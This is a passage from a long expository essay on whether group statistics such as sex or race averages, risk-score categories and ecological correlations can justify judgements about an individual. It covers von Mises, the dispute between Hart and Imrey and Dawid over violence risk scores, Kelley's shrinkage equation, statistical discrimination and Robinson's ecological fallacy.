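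The stricter standard is hard to defend if the aim is accuracy. Accident rates already include the effects of people's choices, and insurers still use them to make good predictions about large numbers of drivers. A better reason for caution is that statistics about people can go out of date. *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds* argues that projecting past social statistics into the future is much harder than it looks, and applies this to arguments for both racial profiling and affirmative action. For example, the ratio of boys to girls among the talent search's top scorers in mathematics fell so fast after the early 1980s that a figure from that time was badly wrong ten years later, whichever policy it was used to support.

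In *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposes that courts choose between classes with the methods statisticians use to choose between models. Under the main one he discusses, Akaike's information criterion, a category such as sex stays in the model only if it improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty. This gives both sides in a lawsuit a common test, so a lawyer can't just pick the class with the most convenient number if the other side has data on a better one.

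But the test is easy to pass with a large sample. If two equally large groups follow normal curves of equal width, the group label passes when n × ln(1 + d²/4) is greater than 2, where n is the number of people measured and ln is the natural logarithm. The sex difference in height passes with four people, and a difference of d = 0.41, like the one in neuroticism, passes with about 50. With nearly 6,000 people, as in the height survey, even a d of 0.04 would pass, although knowing the group would cut the typical error of a guess by only 0.02 per cent. So a difference that passes is worth including in a model, but may be far too small to matter in a judgement about one person.

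Ignoring a person's sex needs a reason too, because it usually means using the average of a wider group instead. Suppose a company has to order uniforms for new employees before meeting them, and it ignores their sex and orders every uniform for someone 168 cm tall. That is 7 cm shorter than the average man and 7 cm taller than the average woman. The company has still used a group average, and the one it chose suits few of its employees.

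The demand for a reason is weaker here, though. John Smith belongs to indefinitely many groups, and an insurer doesn't need to explain why it ignored his red hair. It needs a reason for ignoring a group only once there is good evidence that the group makes a difference among people who are otherwise like him. Even then, the difference may be too small to matter, or better evidence may be available, as it was at the Cosmos Club. The insurer may also think it unfair to charge people according to race or sex, and fairness can be a good reason to accept a less accurate prediction.

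An institution with enough records can test both demands. It can build one model that uses sex or race and one that does not, find the people about whom they disagree, and compare the predictions with what happened to them. If the model without the label does just as well, accuracy is no reason to include it. If it does worse, the institution can see how much accuracy is lost by leaving the label out, and for whom. An overall accuracy figure can hide this, because a model can be accurate for most people and badly wrong about a minority. Behzad and colleagues found that when one of several models predicts well for a sufficiently large minority group, reconciling the models preserves that accuracy, whereas averaging their predictions may lose it.

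## Can a group frequency be one person's probability?

An insurer who has chosen a group for John Smith knows how often people in that group die, but Smith will die only once. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who put the frequency theory of probability into axioms in 1919, thought it meaningless to say that Smith has any probability of dying. Yap retells von Mises's example of a forty-year-old called Mr. X in *Why Read “Probability, Statistics and Truth” by Richard von Mises Now*. An insurance company had examined Mr. X and many similar men and charged them the normal premium, and 11 in 1,000 of them died in the following year. Von Mises called it "utter nonsense" to say that Mr. X therefore had a 0.011 probability of dying that year.

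For von Mises, a probability is the value that a frequency approaches as a series of similar events continues without limit. Whether one man survives the next year is a single event, so it has no such frequency. Von Mises also argued that the man belongs to many groups with different death rates. The philosopher C. D. Broad thought this second argument was unnecessary, because the definition alone makes the probability of any single event meaningless, including the chance of a six on the next throw of a die (Broad, 1937, *Critical Notices*). People who do speak of such chances need only conclude from the argument about groups that they should name the data they are using. Broad saw nothing wrong with saying that Smith's probability of surviving, given only that he is an Englishman of 40, is the survival rate of such men.

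Von Mises's definition also leaves Mr. X with a practical problem. If he knows nothing else about his health, he would be foolish to pay £100 for £1,000 of life insurance for the year, whether or not he calls 0.011 his probability of dying.

The psychologist James Lamiell makes an argument that does not depend on how we define probability. Suppose that among 1,000 employees, test scores and job ratings have a correlation of 0.5. A correlation measures how closely two things rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If we graph each employee as a dot, the correlation describes the whole cloud of dots. A graph of one employee would have a single dot and no correlation. Lamiell concludes that such statistics are knowledge of no one, and that psychologists who collect them are really doing demography. In *Commentary on Lundh’s (2025) Review of Psychology's Misuse of Statistics*, he insists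 that no one can validly generalise about individuals from a correlation found only in a population.

Lamiell is right that no employee has a correlation of 0.5. But an employer who knows an employee's test score can use the correlation to guess her rating, and the typical error of such guesses will be about 13 per cent smaller than without the score. The guess is about her, even though the correlation does not describe her. Lamiell also complains that psychologists who make such guesses confuse frequencies with degrees of belief. That is a fair objection to anyone who calls the result her own probability.

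### A dispute over violence risk scores

Courts face this problem when they hear evidence about how likely someone is to be violent. Some expert witnesses use actuarial instruments, which turn a fixed list of facts about a person into a score. The expert reports how often people with similar scores went on to commit violence. *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments* (Hart, Michie and Cooke, 2007) argues that these scores are nearly useless for judging one person.

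One of their examples was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a 12-item test that sorts people into nine categories. Its developers had followed 618 people released from a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario, and 192 of them (31 per cent) were violent again. (The total sometimes appears as 608, but the nine categories add up to 618.) The table shows five of the categories, with the ranges Hart and colleagues calculated.

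| Category | People | Violent again | Range for the group | Range for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0% | 0–26% | 0–79% |
| 3 | 101 | 12% | 7–20% | 0–84% |
| 5 | 116 | 35% | 27–44% | 3–91% |
| 7 | 74 | 55% | 44–66% | 7–96% |
| 9 | 9 | 100% | 70–100% | 21–100% |

The group ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, which means that the method behind them captures the true rate in about 95 per cent of samples. Hart and colleagues used a formula that Wilson published in 1927. If a share p of n people are violent again, the limits are

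(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

For category 5, p is 0.35 and n is 116, which gives a range of 27 to 44 per cent. To get a range for one person, Hart and colleagues kept p at 0.35 and set n to 1, which gives 3 to 91 per cent. They admitted that this was ad hoc, but concluded that the margins of error for individuals were "so high as to render the test results virtually meaningless".

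Hart and colleagues illustrated the idea with a card game in which a player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. By their method, the player's chance of winning is 74 to 76 per cent over 10,000 deals but 12 to 99 per cent on a single deal. But anyone who knows what is in the deck knows that the chance is exactly 75 per cent on every deal. The player can't be confident of winning a single deal because there is a 25 per cent chance of losing it. They had mistaken uncertainty about the outcome for uncertainty about the probability.

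In an early critical reply, *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, Mossman and Sellke (2007) asked what "individual risk" could mean if all we know about a person is their category. They also explained how to use the group range to make a decision. Suppose the law allows a hospital to detain people whose risk is above 50 per cent. The range for category 5 lies entirely below that, so the hospital can be fairly sure that knowing the true rate would not change its decision. The range for category 7 includes 50 per cent, so the hospital might decide wrongly, but it should still go by its best estimate of 55 per cent.

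In their *Authors' reply* (2007), Hart and colleagues accepted some of the criticisms. They blamed the developers of the tests for using statistical methods that left no proper way to calculate individual margins of error. They added that if their own ranges were wrong, the true margins were "either unknown or incalculable", which was no better for a court.

### Individual and individualised risk

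The fullest refutation came from two statisticians, Imrey and Dawid (2014), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*. They assume for the sake of argument that each person has their own risk. A group's risk is then the average of its members' risks. If four people have risks of 10, 20, 40 and 70 per cent, the group's risk is 35 per cent.

Imrey and Dawid call that 35 per cent an individualised risk when a psychologist applies it to one of the four. It reflects some facts about the person, but the number comes from what happened to other people. The person's individual risk could be 10 or 70 per cent.

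Imrey and Dawid next distinguish confidence intervals from prediction intervals. A confidence interval, like the group ranges in the table, estimates a fixed feature of a population, and it becomes about half as wide if researchers study four times as many people. A prediction interval is a range for the next observation, and it hardly shrinks as the sample grows. For example, a random sample of 2,690 men would give their average height to within about 0.3 cm, but a range with a 95 per cent chance of including the next man's height would still run from about 160 to 190 cm. A prediction interval is little help with violence, because the next person will either be violent or not.

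The range of 3 to 91 per cent is neither kind of interval, and it doesn't show how much individual risks vary within category 5. Imrey and Dawid prove that the data contain no information about that variation. They compare two imaginary populations. In one, everybody has a 60 per cent risk of reoffending. In the other, 60 per cent of people are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to. If researchers follow two people picked at random from either population, there is a 36 per cent chance that both reoffend, a 48 per cent chance that only one does, and a 16 per cent chance that neither does. Larger samples can't distinguish the two populations either, because each person still supplies only one outcome.

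Researchers could tell the populations apart by observing each person over several separate periods. Over five periods, everyone in the second population would have five identical results. In the first population, only about 9 per cent of people would, if the periods were independent. Doctors can estimate a patient's own risk of migraines or epileptic seizures this way, because these happen repeatedly. A court deciding whether to release a prisoner can't use this method, because it can't observe the outcome of several releases before it decides.

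Setting n to 1 does not solve this problem. Wilson's formula describes how results vary between real samples, and in a sample of one person, the share who reoffend can only be 0 or 100 per cent, not 35. The formula is also inaccurate for samples this small. If the true risk is 20 per cent, a supposedly 95 per cent interval from one person includes it only 80 per cent of the time. Even a correct interval would describe the group that person came from, because changing the sample size doesn't change what the researchers are measuring.

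Hart's group made two later attempts with other methods. In 2010 Cooke and Michie used a formula meant for measurements that scatter around a line, as heights do, but reoffending is a yes-or-no outcome. In *Another Look at the (Im‐)Precision of Individual Risk Estimates* (2013), Hart and Cooke analysed 90 sex offenders and reported what they called prediction intervals for individuals. Imrey and Dawid checked the published computer code and found that these were confidence intervals for the average risk of people with the same score. The intervals were wide because only 16 of the 90 men had reoffended, and more data would narrow them.

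### What the critics got right

Imrey and Dawid's argument refutes the range of 3 to 91 per cent, but a man in category 5 may still have a risk far from 35 per cent, and the data do not show how far. Hart and colleagues were right that this margin can't be calculated. But a psychiatrist who interviews the man can't calculate it either, so this uncertainty is no reason to prefer the psychiatrist's judgement to the score.

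The scores do separate people into groups with very different rates of later violence. In the Ontario data, 13 per cent of the 294 people in the four lowest categories were violent again, compared with 82 per cent of the 38 people in the two highest. These figures probably overstate the test's accuracy, because its developers designed it using the same people. Imrey and Dawid also accept that different tests can disagree about the same person, and that a test may work poorly in another place or decade. Whether courts should use such scores at all is partly a question of fairness, which a later section discusses.

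In *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, Mossman (2015) uses the Ontario figures in a story about two sisters who inherit nine jars of pennies. They bet with tickets that pay $1 if a penny drawn at random comes from the Denver mint. After 618 draws, the results match the violence data exactly. In jar 4, 19 of 111 draws were Denver pennies, so one sister thinks 17 cents is a fair price for a ticket. The other knows that the share of Denver pennies changed steadily from jar to jar. She puts the share in jar 4 at 16 to 24 per cent and would gladly buy at 17 cents.

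Each penny either came from Denver or did not, so no penny has a 17 per cent tendency to be a Denver penny. The sisters' prices are still sensible, so a group frequency can guide a decision about a single case even if every individual risk is 0 or 100 per cent. The prices differ because the sisters have different information. The comparison with offenders is imperfect because the sisters know only which jar a penny came from, while a court usually knows much more about a defendant than their category.

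### From group to person, and from person to group

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2018) asks when a group's frequency can be used as one person's probability. On a frequency theory, the cases must be alike in every relevant way, as tosses of the same coin are, but people seldom are that similar. The requirement is weaker if a probability is a personal degree of belief, measured by the odds at which someone would bet. The person betting then only needs to regard the cases as exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the bets.

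In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that people who regard an endless series of cases as exchangeable must expect the frequency to settle at some value, and that if they learned only that value, they should use it as their probability for each case. So a teacher who has just met a large class can assign every student the same probability of failing an exam, even though she knows that some are much more able than others. She can no longer do this once she learns that one of them, Karl, is unusually bright.

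If she wants Karl's risk of failing statistics, she could use his failure rate in other subjects or other students' failure rate in statistics, and the two will usually differ. A third option, which might seem the best, is how often Karl himself would fail if he took the statistics exam repeatedly. Suppose each failure damages his confidence and each pass improves it. Dawid models this with an urn that starts with one red ball, for a pass, and one green ball, for a failure. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

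Karl's chance of failing the first time is 50 per cent, but his long-run failure rate is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, depending largely on his early luck. Dawid notes that crime may work the same way, if each offence makes another more likely. In that case, even a long record of one person's behaviour might not show their initial risk.

Dawid then works in the other direction, starting with probabilities for individual cases and checking their calibration, as the hospital in the previous section checked its readmission model against many groups. Suppose it rains every second day, and a weather forecaster always gives a 50 per cent chance of rain. The forecasts are right on average, but if we check only the odd-numbered days, it rains on all of them or none. Dawid's strictest test checks the forecasts on every set of days that someone could have picked in advance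 using only the forecaster's information. He proved in 1982 that if two forecasters with the same information both pass this test, their forecasts must become almost identical in the long run. The proof doesn't assume that rain has a true probability.

This result still does not determine the probability for any one day. A forecaster could change tomorrow's forecast to anything and still pass, because one day makes no difference in the long run. Also, no method can guarantee forecasts that will pass whatever the weather turns out to be.

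The test also depends on what the forecasters know. A forecaster who knows the temperature and wind speed can give different forecasts from one who knows only when it rained in the past, and both can pass. Similarly, the hospital's 40 per cent for younger men stays right on average after the hospital learns who lives alone. Dawid concludes that an individual risk is always relative to an information base, meaning the facts the forecaster takes into account. For example, 35 per cent is a reasonable estimate of a man's risk if we know only that he is in category 5, but not once we learn that he is paralysed.

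This is close to Broad's answer to von Mises, but Dawid adds a way to test the probabilities. To estimate the risk that a prisoner called Cain will be violent if released, Dawid would consider everything he knew about Cain and other prisoners, then name the odds at which he would bet. Other people could judge those odds by how well his earlier forecasts had turned out. Dawid thinks Cain has no objective risk to compare them with. He also warns that the more facts a forecaster uses, the harder it is to get well-calibrated forecasts, so a court might do better with a few facts specified by law.

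Dawid's approach gives a court a good reason to trust one forecaster over another. But a record of success with 1,000 other prisoners is itself a group statistic, and a forecaster with that record could still be badly wrong about Cain.

### What is a patient's own risk?

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 per cent because she carried a faulty gene, though she added that the risk is different for each woman. Dawid thinks the number came from the website of the testing company Myriad Genetics, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. The estimate of her own risk was apparently the upper limit for a group.

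In 2020, the philosopher Jonathan Fuller discussed the step from a group frequency to one person's probability. If 3 per cent of a population have a heart attack within ten years, one patient's tendency to have one may be much higher or lower. Fuller noted that the risk of a heart attack or stroke ranges from under 1 per cent to over 50 per cent across common groups of patients. He therefore wanted doctors to treat a patient's probability as a degree of belief, which he thought would also leave room for the doctors' experience and judgement.

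Devanesan agrees that a doctor who knows only the population's rate has no better estimate than 3 per cent. But doctors usually know more, and then Fuller's proposal gives them little help. In his example, a patient takes two drugs. The doctor may know the effect of each drug alone, but together they might help more, cancel each other out or do harm. Devanesan argues that without evidence about how the drugs interact, there is no rational degree of belief for the doctor to adopt. He thinks doctors need a model of what causes the illness, from which they can estimate the patient's own tendency to fall ill.

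This goes too far if it means that the doctor can't reason about the combination at all. A doctor who is unsure whether the two drugs are safe together can prescribe only the one that works better, without knowing an exact probability for the pair. But Devanesan is right that some medical questions need more than a well-calibrated forecast. He begins with a doctor who thinks that a patient has a 10 per cent chance of a stroke within five years and that a statin, a cholesterol-reducing drug, will lower that risk. The doctor's forecasts could be accurate both for patients who take statins and for those who don't, and still not show how much the drug would help this patient, because the patients who take it may have been at higher risk before they started.

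## Once something is known about the person, does the group average still matter?

In an online discussion about bias in hiring, one commenter argued that facts about an individual should screen off facts about their group, meaning that once we know the facts about the individual, the facts about the group add no evidence. The commenter compared a woman who wins prizes as a triathlete with a man who watches television for 14 hours a day. She is probably stronger than he is, although men are stronger on average. Another commenter replied that facts about individuals only add to what we know from the group, so the group average always remains evidence.

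How much the group average still matters depends on how accurate the individual information is. In an earlier example, a nurse measured a woman at 178 cm. If the nurse is typically off by half a centimetre, the best estimate of the woman's height is 177.9 cm, compared with 178.0 cm for a man with the same measurement.

Suppose a witness saw someone cross a dark street and guessed the person's height at 178 cm. The witness judges men and women equally well but is typically off by 7 cm, which is about as much as heights vary within each sex. The best estimate is roughly halfway between the guess and the average for the person's sex, or about 170 cm for a woman and 177 cm for a man.

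Reliability, the share of variation that reflects real differences in height, is above 0.99 for the nurse's measurements and about 0.5 for the witness's guesses.

### Kelley's equation

The psychologist Truman Kelley gave a formula for combining a person's score with their group's average. Suppose each score X is the person's true ability T plus a random error E. Within the group, T averages μ, and the errors average zero and are unrelated to ability. The reliability ρ is the variance of T divided by the variance of X.

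The best straight-line prediction of T from X has a slope equal to the covariance of T and X divided by the variance of X. Since the errors are unrelated to ability, that covariance is just the variance of T, so the slope is ρ. The line passes through the group's average, which gives

estimated ability = μ + ρ(X − μ) = ρX + (1 − ρ)μ.

If the reliability is 0.9, people who score 10 points above their group's average are on average 9 points above it in ability, and the other point is luck. Moving the estimate of a person's ability from their score towards the group average is called shrinkage. Brennan (2012) notes in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* that the estimate is the group average for everyone if the reliability is 0, and each person's own score if it is 1.

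The table applies the formula to the university's test, on which the groups average 50 and 55 with a standard deviation of 10. One applicant from each group has scored 60.

| Reliability within each group | Estimate, lower group | Estimate, higher group | Gap in points | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 59 | 59.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 57.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
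| No score | 50 | 55 | 5 | 0.5 |

The gap between the estimates is always 1 − ρ times the gap between the group means, so only a perfect measure makes the group irrelevant. But at a reliability of 0.9, the group adds very little information. The estimates are typically wrong by 3 points, so with a gap of half a point, the applicant from the higher group is more able only about 55 times in 100. Knowing the group cuts the typical error by about 3 per cent if the university has no score, and by only 0.3 per cent if it has one.

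This helps answer the question Edith and Ida raised about their colleagues at Google. If working with a woman for a year reveals as much about her as a test with a reliability of 0.9, a sex difference of d = 0.41 should change an estimate of her by about 0.04 standard deviations. A colleague who has met her only once, briefly, has less reliable information, like the witness in the dark street, so the group average should affect that colleague's estimate more.

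### Why equal scorers drift apart

Suppose the two applicants who scored 60 take a second, equivalent test, and the test's reliability is 0.5. We should expect scores of about 55 and 57.5, even if neither applicant's ability has changed. If they had both scored 52.5 the first time, we should expect the applicant from the lower-scoring group to drop to about 51 and the other to rise to about 54.

When two people from groups with different averages get the same score, the one from the higher-scoring group tends to score higher the next time. Statisticians sometimes call this Kelley's paradox. Eriksson and Häggström (2014), in *Lord’s Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact in Numerical Cognition Research*, explain that two people of unequal ability get the same score when the abler one has worse luck. The abler one more often comes from the higher-scoring group, and will probably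 have better luck next time.

In 2007 Howard Wainer and Lisa Brown illustrated the paradox with medical students' scores, by race, on the American medical school admission test and the first part of the licensing exam. If two groups have different averages, errors in the admission test alone would lead us to expect a gap on the licensing exam between students from the two groups who had equal admission scores. Such a gap would not by itself show that medical schools taught one group worse.

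Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, lists Kelley's equation among formulas that are dangerous to people who don't know them. Eriksson and Häggström give an example from research on how children learn arithmetic. Booth and Siegler trained 105 first graders and concluded that children who placed numbers more accurately along a line benefited more from the training. They compared children with equal scores before the training, but children who were good at the number line also tended to start out better at arithmetic.

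Eriksson and Häggström simulated 1,000 sets of data in which no child's ability changed at all. In over 98 per cent of these sets, the same analysis still showed more improvement among children who were better at the number line. When they reanalysed the real data, test error could account for the whole effect. They acknowledge that perfect tests and real changes in ability could produce identical scores, so the data from before and after training can't show which explanation is right. One solution is to test children twice with no training in between. If the scores of children who started equal still diverge, the training isn't the reason.

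### Four points on the SAT

In another online discussion, two commenters calculated how much a person's sex should affect an estimate based on their SAT mathematics score. They used averages of 499 for women and 532 for men. One assumed a typical measurement error of 30 points for both sexes. Because men's scores vary more, this gave a slightly higher reliability for men (about 0.94) than for women (about 0.93).

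| Score | Estimate for a woman | Estimate for a man | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 499 | 499 | 501 | 2 |
| 532 | 530 | 532 | 2 |
| 600 | 593 | 596 | 3 |
| 800 | 780 | 784 | 4 |

The other commenter used a reliability of 0.9 for both sexes, which gives an estimated true score of 770 for a woman who scores 800 and 773 for a man who does. Both calculations treat scores as normally distributed. That assumption is weakest at 800, the highest possible score, where the test can't distinguish an excellent mathematician from an extraordinary one.

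One of the commenters later wrote that the adjustment is smaller for less extreme scores. Such scores do move less, since a woman's 800 drops by 20 points and a woman's 532 by only 2. But if the reliabilities are equal, the gap between the adjusted scores of a man and a woman who scored the same is constant. At a reliability of 0.9, it is a tenth of the 33-point gap in averages, or 3.3 points, whether they both scored 400 or 800. The gap in the table widens only because the reliabilities differ slightly.

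A difference in spread between two groups can matter even if their averages are the same. *Gender-blind math admissions may be biased against men* (2008) discusses an argument, which it credits to Hanson, about a man and a woman with equally high scores. If men's abilities vary more than women's and the test's errors are equally large for both sexes, the man's score is slightly more reliable, so the estimate of his ability should be moved less toward the average.

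The effect is tiny at realistic values. Suppose both sexes average 50, the test has a reliability of 0.9 for women, and men's true abilities have 1.15 times the variance of women's. A score of 70 then gives an estimated true ability of 68.0 for a woman and 68.2 for a man. At a score of 30, the woman gets the higher estimate.

The commenters disagreed about whether four points matter. One thought they could change the result of thousands of college applications. Another suspected that people who know about the gap in averages adjust for it too much, and end up further off than people who ignore it. This is a serious worry, because it doesn't take much exaggeration to do worse than making no adjustment. If the correct adjustment is four points, an admissions officer who takes ten points off a woman's score is off by six, while one who ignores her sex is off by four.

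### The same formula for employers

Economists arrived at the same formula by asking how an employer who cares only about profit would treat job applicants. Edmund Phelps published a version in 1972, which Aigner and Cain restated and criticised in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977). In this model, the employer sees a test score but wants to know how productive the applicant will be. Competition forces the employer to pay each worker their expected productivity, which is given by Kelley's equation. This is the basic model of statistical discrimination, in which employers treat people differently because their groups differ on average, not out of dislike.

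If the group averages are the same as in the university example and the reliability is 0.5, two applicants who each score 60, one from each group, receive wages of 55 and 57.5. Aigner and Cain did not count this as economic discrimination, because each group's average pay matches its average productivity. They argued that equal pay for equal scores would discriminate against the more productive group.

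But they also pointed out that equally productive workers get different pay. If two workers both have a true productivity of 60, their scores will average 60, but one's wages will average 55 and the other's 57.5. Aigner and Cain called this inequality "profoundly disturbing", but added that it should shrink as employers learn more about their workers.

Phelps also considered groups with the same average but a test that is less reliable for one of them. High scorers from that group are then paid less than people from the other group with the same score, while low scorers are paid more. These effects cancel out in the group's average pay, but not if employers hire only the candidates with the highest estimated productivity. Suppose true productivity averages 50 in both groups with a standard deviation of 10, and an employer hires everyone whose estimated productivity is above 60. If the test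 has a reliability of 0.9 for one group and 0.5 for the other, the employer will hire about 15 per cent of the first group and 8 per cent of the second.

A less reliable test can even create a gap in averages. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes a model by Lundberg and Startz in which workers decide how much to invest in skills before they look for a job. Extra skill raises a worker's expected wage only in proportion to the test's reliability. With the same two reliabilities, members of the group with the noisier test will invest only five-ninths as much as the others and end up less productive on average. An employer who uses that average will predict accurately, but the noisy test helped create the gap in productivity.

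Aigner and Cain doubted that such models explain most discrimination in real labour markets. They expected employers to develop better tests for a group if the existing ones led them to miss good workers. A later section discusses the evidence on hiring.

### Measuring alike and predicting differently

Psychologists have used two definitions of an unbiased test. A test has measurement invariance if people of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whatever their group. It has prediction invariance if people with equal scores do equally well later, on average, whatever their group. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts explain in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (2008) that a test generally can't have both if the groups differ in ability.

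On the university's test, for example, anyone with a true ability of 60 scores 60 on average, whichever group they are in, so the test measures both groups the same way. But if the reliability is 0.5, the people who score 60 have an average ability of 55 in the lower group and 57.5 in the higher group. If the university predicts grades from scores alone, it will overestimate the lower group's grades and underestimate the higher group's.

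American college admission tests show this pattern. Mbekeani and Koretz, in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools*, note that Black and Hispanic students on average earn lower first-year grades than their test scores predict. Some psychologists have concluded that such tests are biased in favour of minority students. Borsboom and colleagues suggest that the overprediction may come partly from test error, which would produce it even if the test measured everyone in the same way.

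Mbekeani and Koretz suggest another reason. These students may have gone to high schools whose graduates of every race do worse at college than their scores predict. To the extent that this is right, a college could improve its predictions by considering which high school a student attended, and knowing the student's race would then improve them less.

Borsboom and colleagues think measurement invariance is the better definition of an unbiased test. They point out that a test-maker could achieve equal predictions by adding questions biased against the lower-scoring group. In the university example, the test-maker would have to take 5 points off the score of every member of the lower group, which few people would call removing bias.

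A test that measures everyone in the same way can still make more mistakes about one group. In an example from the same paper, every applicant is good enough to be admitted. In the group with the lower average, 80 per cent are one unit above the required ability and 20 per cent are two units above. In the group with the higher average, these shares are reversed. If the test's errors have a standard deviation of one unit, it will wrongly reject 16 per cent of applicants who are one unit above and 2 per cent of those two units above. Overall, it will wrongly reject 13 per cent of the lower group and 5 per cent of the higher group.

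Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, corrected part of the original result for groups with unequal spreads. They also proved that the conflict doesn't depend on normal curves, and noted that computer scientists studying algorithmic fairness had found a closely related conflict in 2017.

### Should anyone make the adjustment?

Kelley's equation does not specify which group to use, and Brennan points out that a person has as many shrunken estimates as groups they belong to. Suppose the applicant from the lower group who scored 60 on a test with a reliability of 0.5 attends a school whose pupils average 58, whichever group they come from. The pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 8 and contain as much error as everyone else's. Because the pupils differ less in ability, the reliability within the school is about 0.22,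 and her estimate is 58.4. This is higher than both the 55 she gets as a member of the lower group and the 57.5 for a member of the higher group with the same score.

This is a good objection to shrinking scores towards the average for a sex or race simply because that average is available. It is a weaker objection to shrinkage in general, since the school's average is also a group average. The earlier advice about choosing a reference class applies here too.

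The group average may also be wrong. Suppose the two groups are equally able, with a true average of 55, but the test unfairly takes 5 points off every member of the lower-scoring group. Two people with a true ability of 60, one from each group, will then score 55 and 60 on average. If the university shrinks these scores halfway towards the separate group averages of 50 and 55, the estimates are 52.5 and 57.5, so the unfair 5-point gap remains. Shrinking both scores halfway towards the overall average of 52.5 would reduce the gap to 2.5 points.

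A gap in averages is not enough to show that a test has this fault. The National Council on Measurement in Education, an American professional association, says that criticising tests for reflecting unequal schooling is like "blaming a thermometer for global warming" (*Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores*, 2025). But a test, like a thermometer, can be faulty, so anyone who wants to use the averages needs separate evidence that the test measures both groups in the same way.

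Many people object to the adjustment because it penalises a person for other people's scores. At a reliability of 0.5, an applicant from the lower group needs a score of 65 to get the same estimate as an applicant from the higher group who scored 60. Brennan also notes that shrunken estimates are biased, meaning they are wrong on average for most individuals. If a woman in the lower group has a true ability of 70 and takes the test many times, her scores will average 70, but her estimates will average 60. Most of that shortfall comes from shrinkage, whichever average is used. If the university ignored her group and shrank everyone's score towards the overall average, her estimates would still average only about 62.

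If the university only has to rank its applicants, it can avoid this penalty with little loss of accuracy by using the raw scores. Moving everyone's score towards the same average leaves their order unchanged. The order changes only if the university uses separate averages for the groups, which would make the ranking only slightly more accurate. For tests that combine a score with other data, *Penalized Best Linear Prediction of True Test Scores* proposes a compromise that gives weight both to accuracy and to keeping errors from falling more heavily on some groups. A later section considers whether it is fair to give up any accuracy for this purpose, or to refuse to.

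Collecting more evidence about the person is often the best alternative to using the group average. When a test has a reliability of 0.5, knowing an applicant's group reduces the typical error of the university's estimate by about 3 per cent, while a second, equivalent test reduces it by about 19 per cent. At a reliability of 0.9, the figures are 0.3 and 28 per cent. The group average also affects the estimate less as the applicant takes more tests. For two applicants from different groups with equal average scores, the gap between the estimates falls from 2.5 points after one test with a reliability of 0.5 to 1.7 after two and 0.5 after nine.

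These figures assume that the errors in each test are unrelated to those in the others. If an applicant reads slowly and every mathematics test consists of long word problems, all nine tests will contain much the same error. The university would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as work she completed without a time limit.

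## Does a pattern across people show what is at work in one of them?

A university can predict an applicant's results without knowing what produces them or what would improve them. Similarly, suppose people who usually type 40 words a minute average five errors a page, and people who usually type 80 average two because they have had more practice, but anyone who types faster than usual makes one more error a page for every extra ten words a minute.

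An office manager who hires someone with a usual speed of 80 words a minute can expect about two errors a page. If the manager tells a typist who usually types 40 words a minute to speed up to 80, the errors will rise to nine a page. The averages support only the first prediction, which concerns a new person who resembles people already measured. Nobody in the data changed speed, so the averages can't be used to predict what happens when one typist speeds up.

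### States and people

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist William Robinson criticised a common shortcut in social research. Researchers who wanted to know how two traits were related among individuals often had figures only for areas, so they correlated the percentages across areas instead. Robinson called the results ecological correlations and compared them with the correlations among the 97 million individuals aged 10 and over in the 1930 US census.

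| Correlation with illiteracy | Across 9 regions | Across 48 states | Across individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Being foreign-born | −0.62 | −0.53 | 0.12 |

States with more immigrants had less illiteracy, yet 9.9 per cent of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3.1 per cent of people born in the United States. Most immigrants had settled outside the South, in places where the native-born population had better schools.

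An area's percentages for two traits do not show how many people have both. In New England, for example, 76,000 people were Black and 244,000 were illiterate, out of 6.7 million. Those totals would be the same whether all the Black residents were illiterate or none were. The census found that about 4,000 of them were illiterate.

Robinson gave an equation that connects the correlations. Rearranged, it is

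r = η₁η₂rₑ + √(1 − η₁²)√(1 − η₂²)r_w,

where r is the correlation among individuals, rₑ the correlation across areas and r_w the average correlation within areas. The squares of η₁ and η₂ are the shares of variation in the two traits that lie between areas. If those shares were both 4 per cent, the correlation across areas would have a weight of only 0.04, and the correlation within areas a weight of 0.96. A correlation of −0.62 across areas and 0.15 within them would then produce 0.12 among individuals, as in the immigrant data.

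Robinson concluded that researchers cannot substitute ecological correlations for individual ones. Other writers later called this mistake the ecological fallacy, a phrase he did not use in the paper. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces the idea back at least to a 1939 paper by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike.

### Is it an ecological fallacy to judge a person by a group average?

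People who object to judging a woman by the average for women sometimes call it an ecological fallacy, but the inference Robinson criticised is usually a different one. It would be an ecological fallacy to guess that immigrants in 1930 were more literate than other Americans because states with many immigrants had high literacy. Giving a randomly chosen immigrant that year a 10 per cent chance of being illiterate is different, because that rate was counted among individual immigrants. Robinson treated such figures as correct.

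A guess based on the immigrants' own rate could still be bad. It might ignore evidence, if the guesser has seen the man reading a newspaper, or use the wrong reference class, if the guesser has better figures for immigrants from his country. Neither problem has anything to do with correlations between states.

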